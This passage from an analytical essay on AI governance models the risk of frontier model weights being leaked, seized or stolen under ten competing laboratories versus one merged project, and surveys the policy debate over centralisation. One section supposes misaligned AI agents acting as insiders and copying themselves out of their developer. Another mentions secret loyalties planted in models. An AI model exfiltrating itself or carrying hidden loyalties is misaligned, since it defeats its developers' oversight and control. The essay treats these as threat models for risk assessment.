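5. Adjust for chances that rise and fall together.
6. Weight the result by how much harm the act would do in each arrangement.

The second step is easy to get wrong because the count depends on how access is defined. Sotos counted only about two parties for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although bomb designs are comparatively well known. For biotechnology, he searched a medical database for people who had written about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015 and found about 1.6 million names, but only about 180,000 had five or more papers. A loose definition of access could inflate an AI project's count just as much. A list of people who could steal the model should leave out those who can only send it questions. It should include anyone who can copy all the weights, because a thief would gain what RAND calls a "nearly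 unrestrained ability to abuse" them.

### Opening up the laboratories

Both sides of the debate can get the answer they want by choosing which organisations to look inside. Suppose the head of any organisation has a 1% chance per year of doing something catastrophic. If each organisation counts as one decision-maker, ten laboratories have a 9.6% chance of at least one such act and a single project has 1%. A critic could make the project look worse than the laboratories by counting its staff, host states and political leaders separately, raising its total to 15%, while still counting each laboratory as one decision-maker.

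A fair count also includes the decision points inside each separate laboratory, which has a chief executive and people who can access the weights. Laboratories in the same country also answer to one government. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw a model from foreign users. The head of that government counts once, however many laboratories there are, and still counts after they merge.

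### A worked example

This example concerns getting a complete copy of the newest model out of its safeguards, whether by publishing, seizing or stealing it. All the probabilities below are invented, and the example assumes that everyone listed could do this alone. The ten laboratories are in one country. That country's government backs the single project, and two other states host some of the project's data centres.

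| Who could act alone | Chance per year, each | Number in ten laboratories | Number in one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or director | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| Head of government | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| Foreign host state | 1% | 0 | 2 |
| Person with full access to the weights | 0.01% | 1,000 | 100 or 1,000 |
| **At least one of them acts** | | **20.6%** | **6.8% or 14.8%** |

The totals come from multiplying the chances that each party holds back. For the laboratories and the smaller project, they are

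1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.97 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 20.6%

1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99² × 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6.8%

If nothing changed from year to year, the laboratories would reach a 50% chance of an incident after three years. The project would take 4.3 years to reach the same chance with 1,000 people and almost ten years with 100.

Consolidation removes nine chief executives and adds two host states, so there are seven fewer parties with a 1% chance each of acting unilaterally. One such party is as risky as about 100 people with a 0.01% chance each. The project therefore keeps its advantage until it gives full access to about 1,700 people, which is about 700 more than the ten laboratories do together.

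This break-even point depends on how risky a chief is compared with a member of staff. If every chance in the table were a tenth as large, the break-even point would still be about 1,700. If a chief were only as risky as ten staff, it would fall to about 1,070, and a project that hired freely could easily pass it.

The head of government makes no difference to the break-even point unless the merger changes that person's chance of acting, which it might. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* points out that there is only one president, with limited attention, so a government would probably integrate more closely with one project than with several. In the example with 1,000 people, the president's chance of acting would have to rise from 3% to 9.6% to cancel the benefit of merging.

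### How likely is each person to act?

The nearest thing to evidence for the staff figure comes from exposed secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three to estimate the yearly chance that any one insider gives a secret away. He got about four in a million for both the National Security Agency's internet surveillance and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. He got about 245 in a million for the FBI's use of unreliable forensic methods. The invented 0.01%, or 100 in a million, falls within this range. If the 1% for chiefs and host states stays the same, his lowest estimate would move the break-even headcount to about 18,000 and his highest to about 1,300.

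Grimes presents his estimates as lower bounds because he deliberately used large headcounts. For example, he counted all 30,000 National Security Agency employees, although far fewer would have known about the programme. But he chose only secrets that came out, which pushes the estimates up. The insiders in his cases also exposed wrongdoing, and many people willing to do that would never steal a dangerous model.

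A project's headcount may also change. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed a calculation that treated a group's current size as if it had applied from the beginning. The correct method adds up the risk year by year. If the project started with 100 people with full access and added 100 each year, reaching 1,000 in the tenth year, it would have a 69% chance of an incident over the decade. The chance would be 51% with 100 people throughout and 80% with 1,000 throughout.

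Growth can also make each person riskier. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, partly because each new guard might be working for the attackers. Ghaffarzadegan simulated this risk in *How a System Backfires*, using a model in which each guard is more likely to be an infiltrator when hiring outpaces supervision. Security improved at first, then declined before reaching the desired level.

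*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) lists rushed background checks, tired guards and poor pay among the possible effects of rapid expansion. Interviews suggested that such problems had appeared at some American nuclear plants after 2001. If hurried hiring doubled each person's chance of causing an incident to 0.02%, the 1,000-person AI project would have a 22.9% chance of an incident, which is higher than the laboratories' chance.

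But Bunn also points out that a larger group has enough people for a two-person rule. If every copy of the weights needed two people, and any two willing colleagues could find each other, the staff would add only about 0.5% to the project's risk, and the total would fall from 14.8% to 6.3%. The same rule could bring the laboratories' total down from 20.6% to 12.3%. Almost all the remaining risk would come from leaders, so a large staff would no longer be much of an argument against merging.

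### An effective number of decision points

If each party counts as one decision point, the laboratories in the example have 1,011 and the larger project has 1,004, so a merger looks pointless. If only organisations are counted, the totals are ten and one, and a merger looks ten times safer.

A better measure is the effective number of decision points: the number of independent, equally likely actors that would give the same total risk. If the total risk is P and each of these standard actors has a yearly chance q, the effective number is

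D = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q)

With q set at 1%, the laboratories have 23 effective decision points and the larger project has 16.

As a shortcut, Sotos (2021) shows in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that a party with three times the standard chance counts as roughly three standard parties, provided that nobody's chance is above about 10%. By this count, the laboratories have 10 standard parties for the chief executives, 3 for the head of government and 10 for the staff. The project has 1 for the director, 3 for the head of government, 2 for the host states and 10 for the staff.

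Counting effective decision points shows which reforms are worthwhile. Cutting the project's access list from 1,000 people to 100 would remove nine, while replacing the director with a perfectly trustworthy one would remove only one. Merging two of the ten laboratories without changing their staff would also remove one, reducing the total risk from 20.6% to 19.8%.

Sotos's paper has a more extreme case of the same effect. If 3,000 biologists each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, civilisation would have even odds of lasting 231 years. One more such person would shorten that by only 28 days. Similarly, a merger will achieve little if it removes only a few of the many people able to act alone.

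### Weighting by harm

The laboratories are about 1.4 times as likely as the larger project to have an incident, so the larger project does worse overall if an incident inside it is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as one at a laboratory. For the project with 100 people, the figure is about three.

An incident inside the project could easily be that much worse. If a model escaped, no rival would have a comparable one to defend against it. The escaped model would probably also be stronger than a single laboratory's, because the project's training runs would be larger.

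The extra harm might come from only some of the people on the list. An engineer who leaked the project's model might do no more damage than one who leaked a laboratory's, but a director or head of government who seized the only frontier model could do much more. If every other incident were equally harmful in both arrangements, the larger project would lose its advantage once a seizure by either was about 2.75 times as harmful as an incident at a laboratory.

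The project could also limit damage better. It could put the best security staff in charge of every frontier model, stop using a dangerous one without losing customers, and leave a thief with few chips to run a stolen copy. The staged approvals that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes might help too. But until somebody can write a full safety case for a much more advanced model, the approvals would reduce harm mainly through delay, so a project that refused to wait shouldn't get credit for them in the tally.

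### When the chances move together

The example assumes that every party acts independently, which favours the single project. Suppose all ten chief executives rely on the same safety research and would release a dangerous model in the same years. Together they would then add 1% to the laboratories' risk instead of nearly 10%, and the total would fall from 20.6% to 13.1%, below the larger project's 14.8%. Merging ten people who always make the same decision removes very little risk, and the project's two extra host states still add some.

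However, the host states' decisions might be correlated with everyone else's. If only a war panic could make any leader act, each arrangement would have a 3% chance of an incident from its leaders, set by the head of government's chance of acting. If each arrangement also had 1,000 staff acting independently, its total chance of an incident would be 12.2%. The number of leaders would no longer matter, and the arrangement with fewer people able to copy the weights would be safer.

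These figures give the chance of at least one incident. Correlation does not change the average number of incidents per year, which is 0.23 for the laboratories and 0.16 for the project, but it bunches incidents together, so a bad year might bring ten releases instead of one. Bunching would help the laboratories if the first leaked model did nearly all the damage. If each further release did as much damage as the first, bunching would make no difference and the project would keep its advantage.

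A merger can also create new links between people's chances of acting unilaterally. Sagan uses the term "common-mode error" for a fault that makes every part of a system fail. For example, a fire in one engine can bring down an aircraft whose other engines still work. Suppose the project employs 1,000 people but lets only 100 reach the weights. If a flaw in its access software let all 1,000 reach them for a full year, the project's risk for that year would rise from 6.8% to 14.8%. The same flaw at one of ten laboratories would expose only that laboratory's model, unless they all used the same software.

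A count of decision points should also include AI agents. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* argues that a misaligned model working inside an organisation can pose the same risks as a human insider. Because copies of one model share its faults, thousands of agents with access to sensitive systems might count as a single decision point.

Ten laboratories with their own models could have ten such entries. If each model had a 1% chance per year of getting a copy of itself out, the laboratories' total would rise to 28.2% and the larger project's to 15.7%. But if the cause were a flaw in a training method that all ten laboratories used, their total would rise only to 21.4%. Having fewer models therefore helps most when the models are least alike.

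### When the act is a halt

A merger affects wrongful launches and wrongful halts differently. With ten separate laboratories, any one can release a dangerous model, but all frontier development halts only if the government orders it or all ten stop.

Suppose a real danger appears and each leader independently has a 70% chance of recognising it and trying to stop the work. The ten chief executives would all stop only 2.8% of the time, so a halt would depend mostly on the government and would happen 71% of the time. If the project's director, the head of government and the two host states could each halt the whole project alone, a halt would happen 99% of the time.

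Making work easier to halt also leads to more mistaken halts. If the yearly chances in the table were chances of a wrongful halt, the yearly chance of all work stopping wrongly would be 3% with ten laboratories and 5.9% with one project. Letting each of 1,000 staff halt the project would raise the second figure to 14.8%. The extra mistakes may be worth accepting as long as a pause does little harm.

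### When the ban leaks

The comparison so far assumes that nobody outside the project trains a frontier model. If an outsider did, with a chief executive, 100 people with full access and a government of its own, it would have a 4.9% yearly chance of an incident at the same invented chances. One such outsider would raise the larger project's total from 14.8% to 19%, and two would raise it to 23%, above the ten laboratories' 20.6%. For the project with 100 people, it would take four outsiders to raise the total above 20.6%.

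An outside developer should count against the project only if the project caused it to exist. A Chinese laboratory that would exist whatever the Western companies did counts in both totals, raising them to 24.5% for the laboratories and 19% for the project, and the merger would keep almost all of its advantage. A programme that a state started because it was excluded from the project counts only in the project's total. An estimate of a ban's benefits therefore needs to include both the number of developers the ban would stop and the number it would provoke into starting.

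Giving every outsider the same chances as an ordinary laboratory also ignores how outsiders might differ. People willing to defy a ban are probably less cautious than average, and a secret laboratory could not easily ask outside experts to check its work. But it would have trouble getting enough chips, so its models might be weaker and any accident less harmful.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody knows the real probability for any row of the table, but there are individual cases. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can see after an engineer was accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) describes two safety researchers and a programme manager who lost their jobs after allegedly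 sharing sensitive details with an outside testing group.

Estimating a rate from such cases would require knowing how many people had similar access, for how long, and how many others did the same thing without getting caught. Neither case involves an alleged theft of weights. The three people who lost their jobs may also have thought they were making AI safer, in which case their motives were very different from a spy's.

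The same gap appears in older work on security outside AI. Bunn noted in 2004 that there were no public data on how strongly extra guards helped or hurt security. Sagan recalls in a panel transcript from CISAC (2017), a security research centre at Stanford University, that his exchange with Bunn made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

AI companies may collect better figures without publishing them. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers send insider-threat indicators mainly to regulators, in confidence. This would keep useful information from attackers, but outsiders could not check whether a single project had fewer or safer people with access.

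A tally also hides differences in skill and intent. An average risk of 0.01% per person might describe 1,000 people who are all slightly unreliable, or 999 who would never steal anything and one with a 10% chance of doing so. The total risk is almost the same, at 9.5% and 10%, but the remedies differ. Better working conditions might help with the first group, while only an investigation would find the person in the second. As Sotos notes, one party certain to act makes the total 100%, whatever everyone else does. Someone who joined the project to steal the model, and had the skill to do it, would bring the total close to 100%.

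Bunn suggests judging security against a specified attacker, because guards who could stop three attackers might fail against ten. An AI project could likewise keep separate tallies for a careless employee, an angry one and one working for a foreign intelligence service. Tests could supply some of the numbers. American nuclear sites stage mock attacks with laser weapons, and a project could ask trusted staff to try to copy a harmless file the size of the model. Such a test would show how many people could get the weights out and how quickly security noticed. It would reveal much less about how many of them would want to, and nobody could run such a test on a director or a head of government.

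## The arguments over whether one project is safer

Without reliable figures, people who dispute whether a single project would be safer argue mostly about incentives. Competition pushes developers to hurry, but it also pushes them to behave responsibly, and merging the projects would remove both pressures.

### Racing and the time to pause

A company that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. In Forethought's plan, MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly because it would relieve this pressure. The project could slow down while AI was speeding up its own development, and he thinks even a few months' pause at a time could be hugely valuable. At that stage, it could also use large numbers of AI systems for safety research. He would therefore accept reaching AGI sooner, through larger training runs, if the developers gained more control over when to stop. A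 monopoly might also take fewer dangerous gambles, because it could skip a system it had doubts about without losing ground to anyone.

The length of a pause would depend on who was still working outside the project. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. (He works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) If a paused project has r times as much computing power as its nearest rival, and the rival gets no more chips, the rival catches up after

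8 × log₂ r months

or about 13 months for a threefold advantage and 27 months for a tenfold one. AI systems now do some of this research, so the real figures may be lower.

A pause of a year or two could still be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, a year's delay would need to cut the risk of losing control of AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He expects the first few years of a pause to meet this threshold easily.

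It is less clear that a merger would produce the pause. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, December 2024, updated March 2025) considers merging the West's projects, which are mostly American. Pooling chips would speed up the work, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might merge its own laboratories, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American lead could therefore grow or shrink. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment, however large its lead.

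MacAskill would try to weaken China's motive to race. Under Forethought's plan, countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could join as an ordinary member, but the United States would hold most of the votes, so China would have to trust the United States to keep the promise.

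Rivals might also slow down without merging. Carlsmith gives the example of a country that expects a 50% risk of extinction if it rushes to build superintelligence and a 60% risk if its competitor gets there first. If the competitor is certain to rush, the country has good reason to rush too. But suppose the risk is only 10% if both go slowly. If the country values a future it leads at 1, a shared future at m, and extinction at 0, then rushing alone is worth 0.5 on average and going slowly along with its competitor is worth 0.9m. Going slowly is therefore better for the country if its competitor does the same and m is above about 0.56.

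In that case the two countries need assurance about each other more than they need a joint laboratory. They could get some of that assurance by inspecting data centres. Research on better algorithms is much easier to hide, and Carlsmith thinks that surveillance thorough enough to find all of it would be frightening in itself.

Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could probably curb the race between companies within the United States. They also think competition has a benefit, because companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look more responsible. Anthropic's review of its own tests after the Hugging Face attack is a partial example. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), more than a thousand employees have joined company leaders in calling for a possible slowdown. But such calls are not binding, and Hadshar and Davidson list the failure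 of regulation among the main ways they could be wrong.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software would speed up progress only modestly, in which case developers would have less need for the extra time a monopoly could give them. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, and competition would then do less harm than he feared. He still tentatively considers a coalition project the best feasible option.

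### Internal rules and outside competition

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They say more firmly that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that if one of several companies overcharges, hides a danger or builds a model that favours its maker, customers can go elsewhere, and its rivals have both the expertise and the motive to expose it. A single project's charter could imitate much of this by requiring the project to publish its risk assessments, stay out of political lobbying and let many companies sell access to its models. But they point out that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse. Under MacAskill's plan, for example,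 the United States could change any rule that was not on the list of major decisions. A company can also go back on its promises, but it would still have competitors.

A government might be able to seize several competing AI companies. *AI 132 Part 2 Actively Making It Worse* cites the American government's treatment of the chipmaker Intel as evidence that it can suddenly break norms and take things, even in normal times, and asks why anyone would trust a government not to nationalise AI development as AGI approached. The order that cut foreigners off from Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is a milder example, and the existence of other laboratories did not prevent it. So competition also depends on government policy. It probably still gives some protection, because seizing several companies, each with its own lawyers, staff and investors, would be slower and more visible than changing a rule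 inside a project the government already led.

Power might also become concentrated without a merger. *My rough ranking of different ways superintelligence could be developed* describes a situation in which, without coordination, power is very likely to be centralised whether a company, the United States and its allies, or a broader coalition ends up with superintelligence. The remaining choice would be who holds that power, and a broad coalition might be the least bad option.

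Hadshar and Davidson don't think a monopoly is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. They worry more that the leading project could pull far ahead once AI was doing its research. To prevent this, they would require the leader to sell either cheap access to models nearly as good as its best or the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation. But these requirements are also policies that a government could drop. If one company were about to leave the others behind, competition could no longer restrain it, and the public would depend on those policies, much as it would with a single project.

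### The One Ring

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts whoever uses it. He attributes the corruption to power rather than to AI itself. People, companies and countries behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't, and in time this shapes what they want. Anyone with enough power escapes these pressures, and their subordinates stop bringing them bad news, which distorts their picture of the world. People willing to act somewhat unethically to gain power are also more likely to end up with it, and may then persuade themselves that they were right.

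This worry applies even to a good director, who would be freed from the same pressures as a bad one. Losing those pressures also means the project's early conduct would be a poor guide to its later conduct.

Cotton-Barratt thinks "Three Rings", a scenario with three projects, would be safer than a single project. Competing projects would have to sell their services to the rest of the world, which would make their customers more capable and harder to exploit. Customers could demand evidence that the models had no secret loyalties, and the other projects could punish one that behaved badly. He admits that the three might collude, and that three is still a small number. His essay is deliberately one-sided, and he accepts that high safety standards might be harder to maintain with several projects.

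A coalition would preserve some of this pressure between its members. Japan and Germany could object to American conduct in a way that no department of an American project could. But Cotton-Barratt's argument relies on participants having broadly similar power, which nine founders would not have if one held 52% of the votes and half the chips. He also thinks it especially important that nobody gain too much control over who else has power. MacAskill's plan does not meet this standard unless members count the director's appointment as a major decision.

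### If nobody can build it safely

MIRI (2025) considers one tightly controlled international project with all other frontier development banned, which is roughly what supporters of a single project hope for. It warns that "by far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die."

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think an international project could not make superintelligence safe, because nobody has the technical ability to do it. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare such a project to an international team of alchemists, which could no more turn lead into gold than one alchemist could. No voting rule would help, because every member would share the same ignorance.

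The project could recognise its ignorance and refuse to proceed. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would, because its leaders might see approving research as part of their job. They would have to reject thousands of proposals, probably over decades, while enthusiastic scientists promised cures for cancer and great wealth. The arithmetic supports this doubt. In the earlier example, a five-member board that needed four approvals let a harmful act through only 0.3% of the time. If it judged 1,000 harmful proposals independently, the chance of it approving at least one would be over 90%.

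Yudkowsky and Soares also give two examples. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their 1986 safety test after three earlier attempts, and NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* the same year after three postponements in quick succession. In both cases, they argue, another delay would have been embarrassing. But they chose these cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases don't show how often organisations rightly delay a fourth time. The hydrogen bomb may be a better example, because the scientific advisers did say no and President Truman went ahead anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are less confident about institutions than about the technical problem.

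MIRI's alternative is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would hold back superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Countries would introduce it in stages, locating existing AI chips and monitoring them. In effect, it imposes the ban that a single project would need, without creating the project. As long as nobody built a superintelligent model, no director could misuse one and no engineer could leak one. States could still break the agreement, and everyone who already had a dangerous model would keep it. But the inspectors would have a simpler job than a safety board, because checking that nobody is training a model requires access to fewer trade secrets than deciding whether a new one is safe.

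Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades. Algorithms would improve, new leaders might withdraw their countries, and secret projects might escape notice. He would therefore use the halt for safety research on real AI systems, including research by AI, and would set standards for approving each next step. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather invest in making adult humans more intelligent so that they could work on the problem, but that might take longer than the halt would last. Carlsmith's approach could fit into a few years, but it brings back the institution Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which would repeatedly have to decide whether to approve the next step.

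### Designs between one project and many

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They suggest a single project that does only pre-training (the main training run, which produces a base model) and safety testing. Private companies would then fine-tune the models, meaning train them further for particular uses, and sell access to them. They also suggest an alternative that keeps several projects but requires a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI.

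In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes a narrower monopoly, covering only very large training runs aimed at dangerous abilities, especially automating AI research or chip design. Companies could still compete on everything else, and governments would subsidise helpful systems, such as AI for forecasting or negotiating treaties.

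| Design | Power to act alone that it removes | Power to act alone that remains or appears |
|---|---|---|
| One project trains base models, companies adapt and sell them | Company heads can't start a frontier training run | The director controls the newest base model, and companies may misuse adapted versions |
| Monopoly on dangerous training only | Company heads can't train AI meant to automate AI research | The director controls the most dangerous models, and companies can release permitted ones |
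| Several projects, central approval for larger runs | Company heads can't start a much larger run | Each company can still misuse or leak its existing models, and the central body can block new ones |
| Leader must sell older weights to rivals | The leader can't keep all strong models to itself | Every buyer holds weights that it could leak |

The base-model design helps protect against secret loyalties because it would move the final training of commercial products, the best opportunity to plant one, from the project to several competing companies. A loyalty planted by one company would reach only that company's customers. The project's own copies would not have this protection, and the project would still have the newest model first. Cotton-Barratt discusses a similar arrangement and warns that it leaves a single point of control, because it depends on the project continuing to license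 its models to many companies on equal terms. If ten companies received copies of the weights, instead of only working with them on the project's computers, many people would again be able to leak a frontier model.

The narrower monopoly should provoke less resistance, since outsiders could still profit from advanced AI. Forethought considers it enforceable because only a handful of companies could afford such large runs, and the project could audit them regularly during training or place supervisors inside them. But somebody might fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one, and a limit on large runs might not prevent this. The companies' power to release weights would then matter a great deal, and this design does not restrict it.

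Central approval best separates the power to halt from the power to proceed. Carlsmith compares it to aviation, where an American regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and thinks it could work well within one country. It is harder between rival countries, because evaluators need to see a developer's secrets. If the United States submitted a safety case to an international body with Chinese staff, it would assume that its methods would soon reach China, and China would have the same fear about the United States. No neutral party exists to do the evaluation. This may be why international plans so often turn into plans for one shared project, even when the main aim is a regulator.

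### Facts and values in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts. MIRI thinks alignment is far beyond anyone's present ability, while Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. They expect a merger to make China speed up, though they concede that China may not have enough chips to do so. They and Cotton-Barratt expect rival companies to scrutinise one another effectively, but nobody has tested such scrutiny against a developer that was deliberately hiding something.

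A simple inequality separates these questions from the one about values. Let A be the reduction in the risk of losing control of AI that a merger would bring, D the increase in the risk of permanent dictatorship, and w how bad such a dictatorship would be compared with extinction. On these two risks alone, the merger is worthwhile if

A > w × D

Suppose a merger would halve the risk of losing control and add 10 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. For someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10%, the merger cuts it by 5 points, so they should support the merger only if dictatorship is less than half as bad as extinction. For someone who puts it at 50%, the merger cuts it by 25 points, so they should support the merger even if the two outcomes are equally bad. People with the same values could therefore disagree about the merger because they estimate the risk differently. Hadshar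 and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce the risk of losing control significantly, which explains much of their verdict.

Evidence could narrow the disagreement over A and D but not over w. Extinction would leave humanity no future, while people under a dictatorship might have a good one, or a terrible one that never ended. Carlsmith thinks some advocates of restraint dismiss this trade-off too quickly, and he doubts that anyone can safely ignore permanent authoritarianism.

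Cotton-Barratt would add a harm that the inequality leaves out. If one organisation could dominate the world, everyone else would live at its mercy, which is bad even if it treats them well, just as it is bad to be enslaved by a kind master. On that view, a merger that gave a project such power would wrong people even if nobody abused it. Splitting the key among nine founders would not remove that wrong for countries outside the project.
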